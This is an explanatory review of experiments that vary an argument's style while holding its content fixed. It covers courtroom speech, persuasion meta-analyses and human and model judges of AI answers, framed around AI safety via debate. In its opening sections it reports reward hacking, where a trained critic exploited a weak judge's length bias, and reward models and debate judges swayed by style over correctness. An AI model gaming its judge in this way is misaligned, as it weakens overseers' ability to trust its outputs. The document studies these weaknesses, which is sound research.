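# Experiments that keep an argument's content fixed and change its style

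## What these experiments do and how to read their results

To measure how much style affects a verdict, researchers show judges several versions of the same argument. They keep the content (claims, evidence and reasoning) fixed and vary the style (tone, confidence, length, format and vocabulary). The judges may be people or language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), and they either score the texts or choose between them. If only the style differs, any change in the verdict is due to style.

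The question matters for AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge who may know far less than either decides who won. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that systems trained to win would learn to tell the truth. If the judge follows style over content, training rewards the systems for sounding good, and the proposal fails.

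Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the judge favored long text, so the critic's objections kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time. With critiques capped at 150 words or fewer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic.

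### Why researchers rewrite texts

Comparing the scores of existing confident and hesitant arguments would not isolate the effect of style, though it would be simpler than running an experiment. People who argue well often write well too, and someone with solid evidence has good reason to sound sure of it. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes arguments that three experts rated on 15 qualities. Overall quality was most closely related to logical cogency, effectiveness in persuading readers, and reasonableness. Highly rated arguments are therefore likely to be strong in both logic and rhetoric, and the ratings alone don't show which of the two impressed the judge.

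Length has the same problem. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that the longer answer wins 56 to 63% of the time in open datasets of preferences between AI answers. The judges may prefer length itself or the extra information in longer answers. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give a less obvious example in *RATE*: if the gloomy texts in a collection also have more typos than the cheerful ones, comparing the two groups measures the effect of typos as well as mood. Mood can then appear to have a large effect on a judge that ignores it.

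Statistical adjustment accounts only for the differences a researcher has measured. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, found that a preference for formal language held up under extra checks, while the apparent effects of certainty and hedging did not. It concluded that identifying the effect of a comment's language would require an intervention that changes one property and holds the rest fixed, which is what rewriting does.

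In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. They had the language model Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each. The instructions mostly concerned hedges, such as "may" or "appears to", which weaken the writer's commitment to a claim, and boosters, such as "clearly", which strengthen it.

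The team then ran a manipulation check, which tests whether the intended feature changed. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words and the confident ones 0.8, so the rewriting had worked. The team also used automatic similarity measures to check content equivalence, which means that both versions make the same claims on the same evidence. This is harder to check. *Content vs. Form* (2026), which uses model rewrites to separate content from style in essays, points out that such a comparison is causal only if the rewrite changes style alone. A rewriter can easily make off-target changes, such as correcting a typo without being asked.

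Six language models then acted as reviewers. Each received one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers calculated the difference between the two ratings of the same paper. Both versions had the paper's strengths and weaknesses, so these cancel out in the difference.

The result is a treatment effect, the average change in the verdict caused by changing one feature and nothing else. If R stands for the judge's score, the treatment effect is the average over all texts of

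R(styled version) − R(plain version)

The size of the measured effect depends on which plain version is used for comparison. Comparing a confident version of a paper with a heavily hedged version will usually show a bigger effect than comparing it with the original.

### Separate scores and side-by-side choices

Some experiments show the judge both versions together and ask which is better. The results can differ greatly from those of separate scoring. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four language models from 2024 on pairs of texts that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. One text in each pair had a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and the prompt told the models to judge only how well the texts followed the instructions. When the models scored the texts separately, the two scores tied 85 to 93% of the time. When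 they compared the texts side by side and could still declare a tie, they did so only 2 to 7% of the time.

When two texts have the same content, a judge under pressure to pick a winner has little to go on except their style and order. This seems to be true of people too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research which found that both human and model judges were more biased toward length and tone when they compared texts side by side.

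Side-by-side experiments are closer to debate, because a debate judge also compares two sides. But the sides in a real debate also differ in content, and a judge who can weigh that difference may rely less on style. Side-by-side choices also produce only wins, losses and ties, so they can't give the treatment effect defined above, which needs scores.

### One experiment, six measures

Studies report their effects in several ways, and the same data can look dramatic or trivial depending on the measure. In an invented experiment, a judge rates each of 100 texts twice from 1 to 10, once in a confident version and once in a plain one. The confident version scores one point higher for 20 texts, one point lower for 8, and the same for the other 72. The ratings have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 1.2 points, and a text needs at least a 5 to be accepted.

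| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ratio | 20 ÷ 8, ties left out | 2.5 |
| Net share | (20 − 8) ÷ 100 | 12 percentage points |
| Mean difference | (20 − 8) × 1 point ÷ 100 | 0.12 points |
| Standardized mean difference | 0.12 ÷ 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Correlation r | version (plain = 0, confident = 1) against score | 0.05 |
| Decision flips | 6 texts rise from 4 to 5, 1 falls from 5 to 4 | 7 in 100 |

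The mean difference is the treatment effect in the units of the judge's scale. Dividing it by the spread of the scores gives the standardized mean difference, or Cohen's d, which lets readers compare a study that used a 10-point scale with one that used a 7-point scale. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, so 0.10 is very small. Readers also need to know which spread a study divided by. The spread of the 100 differences is only about 0.52 points, and dividing by that gives 0.23 from the same data.

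The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together. An r of 0.05 between version and score means that the choice of version accounts for 0.25% of the variation in scores, because 0.05 squared is 0.0025. Some studies instead correlate scores with a count, such as the number of hedges in a text, so their r describes how closely scores follow that count rather than the choice of version.

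A decision flip occurs when the judge accepts one version and rejects the other. The number of flips depends heavily on how close the scores are to the cutoff for acceptance. If this judge had rated all 100 texts between 7 and 9, the same preference for confidence would have flipped no decisions.

Of the six, the preference ratio is the easiest to misread, because it leaves out ties. A ratio of 2.5 can suggest a strong bias even when the average rating rises by only about an eighth of a point, as in the invented example. If 4 texts had scored higher, 1 lower and 95 the same, the ratio would rise to 4 but the mean difference would fall to 0.03. With 46 higher, 34 lower and 20 tied, the ratio would fall to 1.35 and the mean difference would be 0.12 again. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found the same split as in the invented example for one of their reviewers, GPT-5.5: 20% higher, 8% lower and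 72% tied. They report a ratio of 2.7 rather than 2.5 because the percentages are rounded, with average ratings of 3.6 for the confident versions and 3.5 for the cautious ones.

### How much scores move by themselves

A language model can give the same text a different score each time, so some of those 28 changed ratings may have nothing to do with style. Scoring an unchanged text repeatedly shows how much its ratings vary by chance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review the same 10 papers 10 times. Ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5's noise was several times larger than the gap of 0.1 between its two averages. Averaging over 504 papers can reveal a gap too small to see in a single pair of ratings, because random variation largely cancels out.

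This baseline matters most for decision flips. In a separate comparison, the same team rewrote the papers to resemble the English of native or non-native writers. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave both sets the same average rating of 4.7, but its decision flipped for 22% of the papers, 11.1% in one direction and 10.9% in the other. Reporting only that style "changed the decision in a fifth of cases" would have been accurate but badly misleading. The difference between the two directions is a better guide to a systematic preference.

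Side-by-side verdicts also change when the same comparison is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict, and on one question 56% did. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of this variation probably comes from sensitivity to order. A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. Kenton and colleagues dealt with the noise by asking their judge eight times and averaging the votes.

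People remember what they have just read, so repeat scoring is awkward with human judges. Researchers can instead randomly assign each version to different people and average over many of them to reduce the noise. In either case, a significance test measures how easily chance alone could produce the result. A fair coin tossed 28 times gives a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 about 4 times in 100, so the invented experiment is decent but far from conclusive evidence of a style effect.

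### From a style effect to a wrong verdict

A judge can favor confident prose and still pick the correct argument every time. If confidence adds 0.12 points to an argument's score, it won't change the judge's choice when correct arguments otherwise score two points higher than incorrect ones. When they score only 0.05 points higher, the judge will pick the incorrect argument if it is the only one written confidently. If both are written confidently, the bonus cancels out. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by testing only one argument in two styles. They need to test correct and incorrect arguments, each in both styles, so that style sometimes favors the correct argument and sometimes the incorrect one.

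*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind for reward models, which are trained to score a text by how much people would like it. In one example, a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

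The full test presents each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations. Wang and colleagues tested a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 on all nine. It picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when the correct answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect answer had the richer style. Accuracy in the last condition was 28.2 percentage points lower than when the styles matched, and worse than chance. The average over all three conditions, 66.9%, hides nearly all of this drop. Some of the drop may come from content, since the short answers summarize the detailed ones and leave things out.

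In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who had committed the crime in a detective story. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. In half of the debates that contained a rhetorical device, the side accusing the real culprit used it, and in the other half the side accusing an innocent suspect did. The devices moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

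That figure probably overstates the effect of an average piece of rhetoric, because Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one of six model judges and had pushed none the other way. It also reflects changes in content as well as style, since the wordy versions added a supporting reason and another device consisted of logical fallacies. Jargon came closest to a pure change of style. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, but the study had too few readers per device to distinguish that from zero.

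## People judging the same message in confident and hesitant speech

The oldest experiments of this kind grew out of recordings of real trials. In the summer of 1974, researchers taped every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, collecting more than 150 hours of courtroom speech. Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978), in *Power of Language*, used the tapes to identify common styles of testimony. Research outside the courts had already suggested that how people speak reflects their social position and affects what listeners think of them.

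O'Barr called the hesitant style "powerless" because he linked it to low social status. Its speakers hedge ("I guess"), hesitate ("um", "you know") and add tag questions ("isn't it?"). His list also included intensifiers ("very, very dark"), although these look more like boosters than hedges. Later researchers mostly dropped them and kept the other three. "Powerful" speech is speech without the markers, so the experiments measure what a speaker loses by sounding hesitant, not whether adding boosters to a plain text would help.

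Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978) tested the courtroom observations in an experiment. People judged the same testimony with or without the markers, and they found the witness more credible and attractive without them. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (Hosman and Wright, 1987) varied hedges and hesitations separately in a simulated trial. Speakers who used few of either made the best impression. The markers also affected judgments of guilt.

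### Credibility and agreement

A hesitant speaker can seem less credible and still persuade people, so researchers measure agreement with the message separately from impressions of the speaker. Early results on agreement conflict. Gibbons, Busch and Bradac (1991) found that hesitant language made people think less of the speaker but had no effect on agreement. Sparks, Areni and Cox (1998), in *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality*, found that it made people think less of the speaker in every medium, and that it reduced agreement among people who heard or watched the message but not among those who read it.

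*The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* (Smith, Siltanen and Hosman, 1998) compared speakers with three levels of expertise. Hesitations reduced agreement only when the speaker was highly expert, perhaps because people expect experts to be fluent. Hedges instead affected how authoritative the speaker seemed, and that effect also depended on expertise.

The gap between credibility and agreement is clearest in *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition* (Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen, 2002). In this experiment, 115 students read a speech of about 320 words in favor of higher parking fees at a university. The speech made either strong arguments, supported by a professor's published findings and a survey of administrators, or weak ones, supported by a philosophy student's opinion and an informal poll of friends. Each had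 a clean version and a hesitant version with 15 or 16 added hedges, hesitations and tag questions.

On 7-point scales, the hesitant speaker scored 3.53 and the confident speaker 4.90 for control over others, a measure that included seeming strong, authoritative and certain. For self-control, the hesitant speaker scored 4.21 and the confident speaker 5.74. Both gaps are about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. Yet in the main analysis, style had no significant effect on agreement with the higher fees. Strong arguments raised agreement from 3.36 to 4.43.

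A second analysis, which traced how the measures influenced one another, did find a direct effect of style on agreement, somewhat smaller than that of argument strength (0.25 against 0.31 in standardized units). This is weaker evidence, because Hosman and colleagues tried many possible links and kept the significant ones, and they warn that the resulting model may not fit other data.

The rewriting also changed some of the content. The professor reported a pattern "in virtually every case" in the strong speech, but only "in some cases" in the hesitant one. This weaker evidence should have made the hesitant speech less convincing regardless of style, so it is more notable that the two versions did not clearly differ in their effect on agreement.

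Sparks, Areni and Cox used the elaboration likelihood model to explain why the medium might matter. In this theory of persuasion, people with the time and motivation to think weigh the arguments, while others rely on simple cues such as how sure the speaker sounds. Listeners have less time to think than readers, who can slow down or go back. Areni and Sparks (2005), in *Language power and persuasion*, then found that confident language was more persuasive in print as well as on video, which the explanation doesn't predict. Their next experiment tested the role of time directly.

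### Hesitant speech and the strength of the argument

Sparks and Areni (2008), in *Style Versus Substance*, had 118 business students read a testimonial for an invented computer scanner. In the strong version, the scanner took 5 to 10 seconds per document, cost under $200 and had a five-year warranty. In the weak version, it took 5 to 10 minutes, cost $300 and had a 30-day warranty. The hesitant texts contained 48 markers of hesitant speech, roughly one for every dozen words of the original, and only 12 were hedges. Some students had five minutes to read the page and others had 20 seconds. All the students then rated the scanner from 1 to 7.

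| Reading time | Arguments | Confident | Hesitant | Loss from hesitancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Strong | 5.68 | 4.42 | 1.26 |
| 5 minutes | Weak | 3.70 | 3.04 | 0.66 |
| 20 seconds | Strong | 5.13 | 4.05 | 1.08 |
| 20 seconds | Weak | 3.63 | 3.44 | 0.19 |

Overall, hesitant speech lowered the scanner's score by about 0.8 points, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Strong arguments raised it by about 1.4 points. The effect of hesitancy did not depend significantly on reading time.

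The good scanner still scored higher when described in hesitant language than the bad one did in confident language, but the margin was much smaller than when both speakers sounded confident. With five minutes to read, the margin was 0.72 points instead of 1.98.

The table also suggests that hesitancy hurts strong arguments more than weak ones. If so, style changes how much argument quality counts, as well as raising or lowering ratings by a fixed amount. A fixed penalty would cancel out when a judge compares two hesitant debaters, but if hesitancy makes quality count for less, the judge will find it harder to tell which one has the better argument.

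With only 13 to 15 students in each group, chance could easily have produced this pattern in the ratings of the scanner. The pattern was much clearer in the thoughts that Sparks and Areni asked the students to write down. Two coders who did not know the hypotheses sorted these thoughts by subject and by whether they were positive or negative.

Among students with five minutes to read, strong arguments in confident language drew an average of 1.20 more positive than negative thoughts. Weak arguments, also in confident language, drew 3.07 more negative than positive thoughts, a gap of 4.27. In hesitant language, the gap was only 1.34, and the weak arguments drew much less criticism.

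The likely reason is distraction. In the five-minute groups, hesitant language cut the average number of thoughts about the arguments from about 3.5 to 1.4 and raised the number about the speaker from 0.7 to 2.9. Sparks and Areni had reported in 2002 that hesitant language reduced the effect of argument quality on persuasion. In the 2008 experiment, it reduced the effect of argument quality on thoughts but not on attitudes.

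Sparks and Areni acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged students to think about the speaker. Students had to consider whether the testimonial would suit an advertisement, which makes the speaker's manner relevant. Someone who has to decide which side is right might give that manner less attention.

Hosman and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in the parking experiment for thoughts about supporting evidence. Hesitant language drew more criticism of the evidence when the arguments were weak but made no significant difference when they were strong, so argument quality affected these thoughts more when the speech was hesitant. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they sorted thoughts differently and used different topics, but it is too early to treat the distraction effect as a general rule.

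Most of these experiments also test several markers together, which makes their results hard to apply to AI debate. A written argument may contain many hedges but rarely an "um". The combined effect of 48 markers, only a quarter of them hedges, is weak evidence of how a handful of hedges would affect the way an AI system's answer is judged.

### The same words in a different voice

Adding or removing a hedge changes the words and can change the claim too. Researchers can avoid this by using speech, because the same sentence can sound confident or doubtful. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, asked 24 people to read a positive review of a television aloud twice, in random order. They were told to read normally in one recording and to persuade a future listener to buy the television in the other. Speakers had to keep to the script but could deliver it however they liked.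 Three of them added a stray word in one recording, but excluding those recordings did not change the conclusions.

Each of 713 listeners then heard one recording and rated the television on a 7-point scale. The average rating was 5.17 after a persuasive reading and 5.01 after a normal one. The standardized mean difference was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.29, which barely excluded zero. In the second experiment, with 49 speakers and 1,104 listeners, the difference was 0.18 (0.07 to 0.29). The second experiment reused the 24 original speakers, so the two results are not fully independent.

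In the third experiment, 45 people each wrote a recommendation of a task that involved guessing emotions from faces and, as before, recorded it in two ways. Then 1,086 listeners rated how much they would like to do the task. Persuasive delivery raised the rating from 4.51 to 4.86, a standardized difference of 0.28. Van Zant and Berger had also told about half the speakers to write persuasively. Listeners rated the task no higher after hearing those texts (4.65) than after hearing the others (4.73), but this comparison mixes style with content because each speaker wrote a different text.

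In the last experiment, 1,313 people heard a recommendation of the faces task and then chose between that task and a similar one. Of those who heard the normal delivery, 76% chose the faces task, compared with 81% of those who heard the persuasive delivery. The experiment used only two speakers. Van Zant and Berger picked them because each speaker's normal and persuasive readings differed in volume by a typical amount and in little else, and they caution that these two speakers may have been unusually persuasive.

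Listeners also thought the persuasive readers sounded more confident, by 0.19 to 0.49 standard deviations. In each of the three experiments with ratings, the effect on perceived confidence was slightly larger than the effect on attitudes. The gap between the effect on the speaker's image and the effect on agreement was much larger in the parking experiment.

Very small changes in the voice seem to have been enough to influence listeners. Readers trying to persuade spoke louder, varied their volume more and raised their pitch, but only the two volume measures predicted listeners' attitudes. When Van Zant and Berger recorded 44 new speakers with clip-on microphones, the persuasive readings were one decibel louder on average.

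Persuasive delivery still worked when listeners knew about the attempt to persuade them. In the first experiment, some saw a notice that the manufacturer had paid for the review. In the second, some heard the speaker admit to wanting to convince them. Both warnings lowered opinions of the television, but persuasive delivery raised them about as much with a warning as without one. In the third and fourth experiments, listeners could tell from the voice that the speaker was trying harder to persuade them. In the fourth, they even rated the persuasive readers as more sincere.

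Listeners may have had a sensible reason to respond to tone. In the fourth experiment, they also reported what they thought of the speaker, and the best explanation for the effect of confidence was that confident speakers seemed to like the task more. When someone recommends a product or a task, how much they like it is useful evidence. A debater will sound convinced of whichever side they are assigned, so the same inference would mislead a judge. None of these experiments had a correct answer, so they can't show whether tone makes people worse at finding one.

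### Typical effects across many experiments

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalyzed 30 meta-analyses, each of which combined the results of many experiments on one choice in designing a persuasive message. Together they covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants, and each study compared two versions of a message. The average effects of the 30 choices ranged from almost exactly zero to r = 0.29. The median was 0.10, equivalent to a standardized mean difference of about 0.20.

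Earlier reviews found similar figures. O'Keefe and Hoeken cite an average of 0.18 across nine meta-analyses in 1998 and medians of 0.11 and 0.13 in more recent reviews. These figures measure how much more persuasive one version is than another, so they can be small even when both versions are highly persuasive.

Many of the 30 choices change the content, for example by adding evidence, stating a conclusion or mentioning the other side's case. The first four rows below come closest to changing style alone, and the last two change content.

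| Choice | Effects combined | Average r | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or less intense language | 15 | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| Rhetorical questions or statements | 18 | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| Faster or slower speech | 44 | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.50 |
| Metaphorical or literal language | 91 | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

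The four style choices average about 0.05, half the median for all 30, while the two content choices come to about 0.2. The comparison is rough because there is no common unit for the size of a change. A researcher can make the weak argument as weak as the experiment requires, which determines how large the effect of argument strength can be. Even the style rows don't keep content perfectly fixed, since a metaphor can suggest something that the literal version does not.

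Hesitant language is not among the 30 message choices O'Keefe and Hoeken included, because they required at least ten effects per choice and Burrell and Koper's (1998) meta-analysis of powerful language had fewer. So few effects give weak support for a general estimate, especially when the individual studies disagree as much as these do.

The last column of the table gives 95% prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect would fall in a new study of the same kind. A confidence interval is usually much narrower because it describes uncertainty about the average effect. For metaphor, the confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.09, so metaphors very probably help on average. The prediction interval runs from −0.12 to 0.25, so a metaphor could easily have a negative effect in a particular message. Twenty-eight of the 30 prediction intervals included both positive and negative values.

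*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, an earlier meta-analysis that also found an average effect of 0.07, reports an effect of 0.42 for a single new metaphor with a familiar subject, placed early in the message. Researchers often hope to find such large effects behind a small average, but O'Keefe and Hoeken's results are a reason for caution. Where they could divide the studies by audience or type of message, the condition with the largest effect for each choice was typically only about 0.06 above the overall average.

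The metaphor studies also suggest that style may not work mainly by improving the speaker's image. Metaphors changed attitudes slightly but had almost no effect on how competent (r = −0.01) or trustworthy in character (r = −0.02) the speaker seemed. Hesitant speech, by contrast, changes the speaker's image more than it changes attitudes. Because a style can affect either one more than the other, a measure of credibility is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement.

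Such small and variable effects make any single experiment hard to interpret. Hosman and colleagues used one topic and one basic script for each level of argument strength, and Sparks and Areni did much the same, so neither study shows whether hesitancy would have the same effect in other texts. Van Zant and Berger's first three experiments are stronger in this respect because they compared two readings by each of dozens of speakers.

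Sample size is the other difficulty. An experiment that splits 115 people between two versions has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a standardized difference of 0.2. To reach statistical significance, the difference in the sample has to be about 0.37, nearly twice the true size, so small studies that report an effect will tend to overestimate it. This may partly explain the loss of 0.7 standard deviations in the scanner experiment, although 48 markers is also an unusually large number for a single page. After their first experiment found a smaller effect than they expected, Van Zant and Berger planned the next two to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, which took about 1,100 listeners per experiment.

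## People judging AI answers rewritten for confidence and length

Factual questions have correct answers, unlike the topics in the speech experiments. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people language models' answers to such questions, varied the confidence and length of the explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

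The answers came from three models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers prompted each model to explain why it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Some prompts set no limit on length and others asked for as few words as possible. A third kind of text was a single sentence with no explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Each answer therefore had nine versions, one for each combination of confidence level and kind of text. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while the single sentences had about 9.

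The 179 readers each judged 40 answers and saw each question only once, in one of the nine styles. The researchers had recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, but did not show it to the readers.

Readers rated an answer as more likely to be correct when the model wrote "somewhat sure" rather than "not sure", and most likely when it wrote "sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short explanations more than bare statements.

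Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence for an effect. The factor was above 100 for both steps in confidence with all three models, above 100 for adding a short explanation to a bare statement, and 25 for making the explanation long. These factors don't measure how large the effects are, and the paper gives the average ratings only in a chart.

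### Higher confidence without better judgment

A reader can become more confident in an AI system's answers without getting better at telling which are correct. In this invented example, a reader rates two correct and two incorrect answers from 0 to 100%.

| Version | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Average | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 70, 50 | 60, 40 | 55 | 0.75 |
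| Long explanations | 80, 60 | 70, 50 | 65 | 0.75 |
| Wording that tracks accuracy | 80, 60 | 50, 30 | 55 | 1.00 |

Discrimination is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher rating. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. With short explanations, the reader ranks three of the four pairs correctly. Long explanations add 10 points to every rating, so the order stays the same. Since half the answers are correct, the reader's average rating goes from 5 points too high to 15 points too high. In the last row, the average is the same as in the first, but the reader ranks every pair correctly.

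In the real experiment, long explanations similarly made readers more confident without helping them spot mistakes. Discrimination averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favors no difference.

Both scores are also slightly lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that other readers achieved with the models' default explanations, likely in part because the wording was random. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so a model's "I am sure" was unrelated to whether its answer was correct, and readers who relied on it added noise to their ratings.

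To see what would happen if the wording were informative, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's own probability: "not sure" for low probabilities, "somewhat sure" for medium ones and "sure" for high ones. The table shows discrimination with and without this filter.

| Model | Model's own probability | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording | Readers, matched rewrites |
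|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 | Not tested |

Matching also reduced calibration error, the average gap between readers' ratings and the share of answers that were correct. For GPT-3.5, it fell from 0.26 to 0.15. The researchers chose the cutoffs between low, middling and high probabilities to give good results on the same data, which makes these results look better than they otherwise would. But the discrimination score for GPT-3.5 is still 0.65 when averaged over all the cutoffs they tried.

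The last column comes from a follow-up with 81 people, which matters because the nine original versions differed in content. A model that has to explain why it is "not sure" will give reasons to doubt its answer. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had chosen the correct answer, velocity, but its short "not sure" explanation said that the carts might have different velocities and ended by endorsing another option. Readers who trusted that answer less were responding to its content as well as its tone.

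In the follow-up, the models instead rewrote one default explanation as if they were very sure, somewhat sure or not sure. In the published example, the physics is nearly identical in all three versions. Readers did about as well with these rewrites as with the original versions, so confident or hesitant wording seems to affect readers even when the reasoning hardly changes.

Matching the wording to the model's probability helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it. A debate judge may be in a better position, because the other side has already supplied an alternative.

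### Errors that readers miss in assertive text

Confident wording can also affect people who are looking for mistakes. In an early study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each text, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rate.

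| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported too few errors in every style, and the shortfall was largest for assertive texts. They reported errors in those texts at about a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half for cautious texts. A text's complexity made little difference to how many errors they reported.

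The models wrote each text from scratch rather than rewriting a single original, so these differences may not be due to tone alone. For example, under normal conditions, one model answered a question about how to make sloe gin with a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals to answer rose from 3.5% to 24%, but the table excludes them. Some kinds of error may also be easier to spot than others, whatever the tone.

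### Newer experiments that keep the answer fixed

In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, people relied more on an AI system's answer when it came with an explanation. The effect of making the explanation sound confident was less consistent across experiments.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came much closer than Hosking and colleagues to changing style alone. They showed each of 800 people an image and description of a social situation, and an AI system's reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Most of the reasoning contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers made the tone hedged, neutral or confident by changing words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", which hardly affected the length.

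When the wording was hedged, 50.4% of people said that the reasoning contained an error, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Yet wording had no significant effect on trust in the system or agreement with its verdict. On a 7-point scale, agreement averaged 3.70 for hedged wording, 3.85 for neutral and 3.78 for confident.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording discourages scrutiny, but their averages seem to include reasoning with no error in it. Across all tones, people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed cases and 15.5% of the sound ones, so an average of 40 to 50% only makes sense if it combines the two. Confident wording may partly have made people less willing to report an error whether or not the reasoning was flawed, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. But the effect was strongest for missing steps,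 which suggests that people did overlook some real errors.

Agreement barely changed, perhaps because people have their own views on moral questions. When the reasoning was sound, their agreement averaged 5.86 if the verdict matched the accepted label and 2.54 if it did not. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had more reason to depend on the wording because few of them could have answered the questions unaided.

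Strongly persuasive language can be counterproductive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length.

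People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Persuasive language did not increase reliance further, and reliance fell somewhat with the extreme version. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, apparently because people also followed incorrect predictions more often.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people yes-or-no answers to difficult questions, with or without an explanation. Explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with incorrect answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed more often with incorrect answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations led people to accept more answers. The share of accepted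 answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against.

These experiments add content as well as length, and people notice some of the added content. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Even experiments that compare brief and extensive explanations rarely vary length alone. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the brief text gave the first sufficient piece of reasoning and the extensive text gave three separate reasons.

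### Is it reasonable to trust a confident answer?

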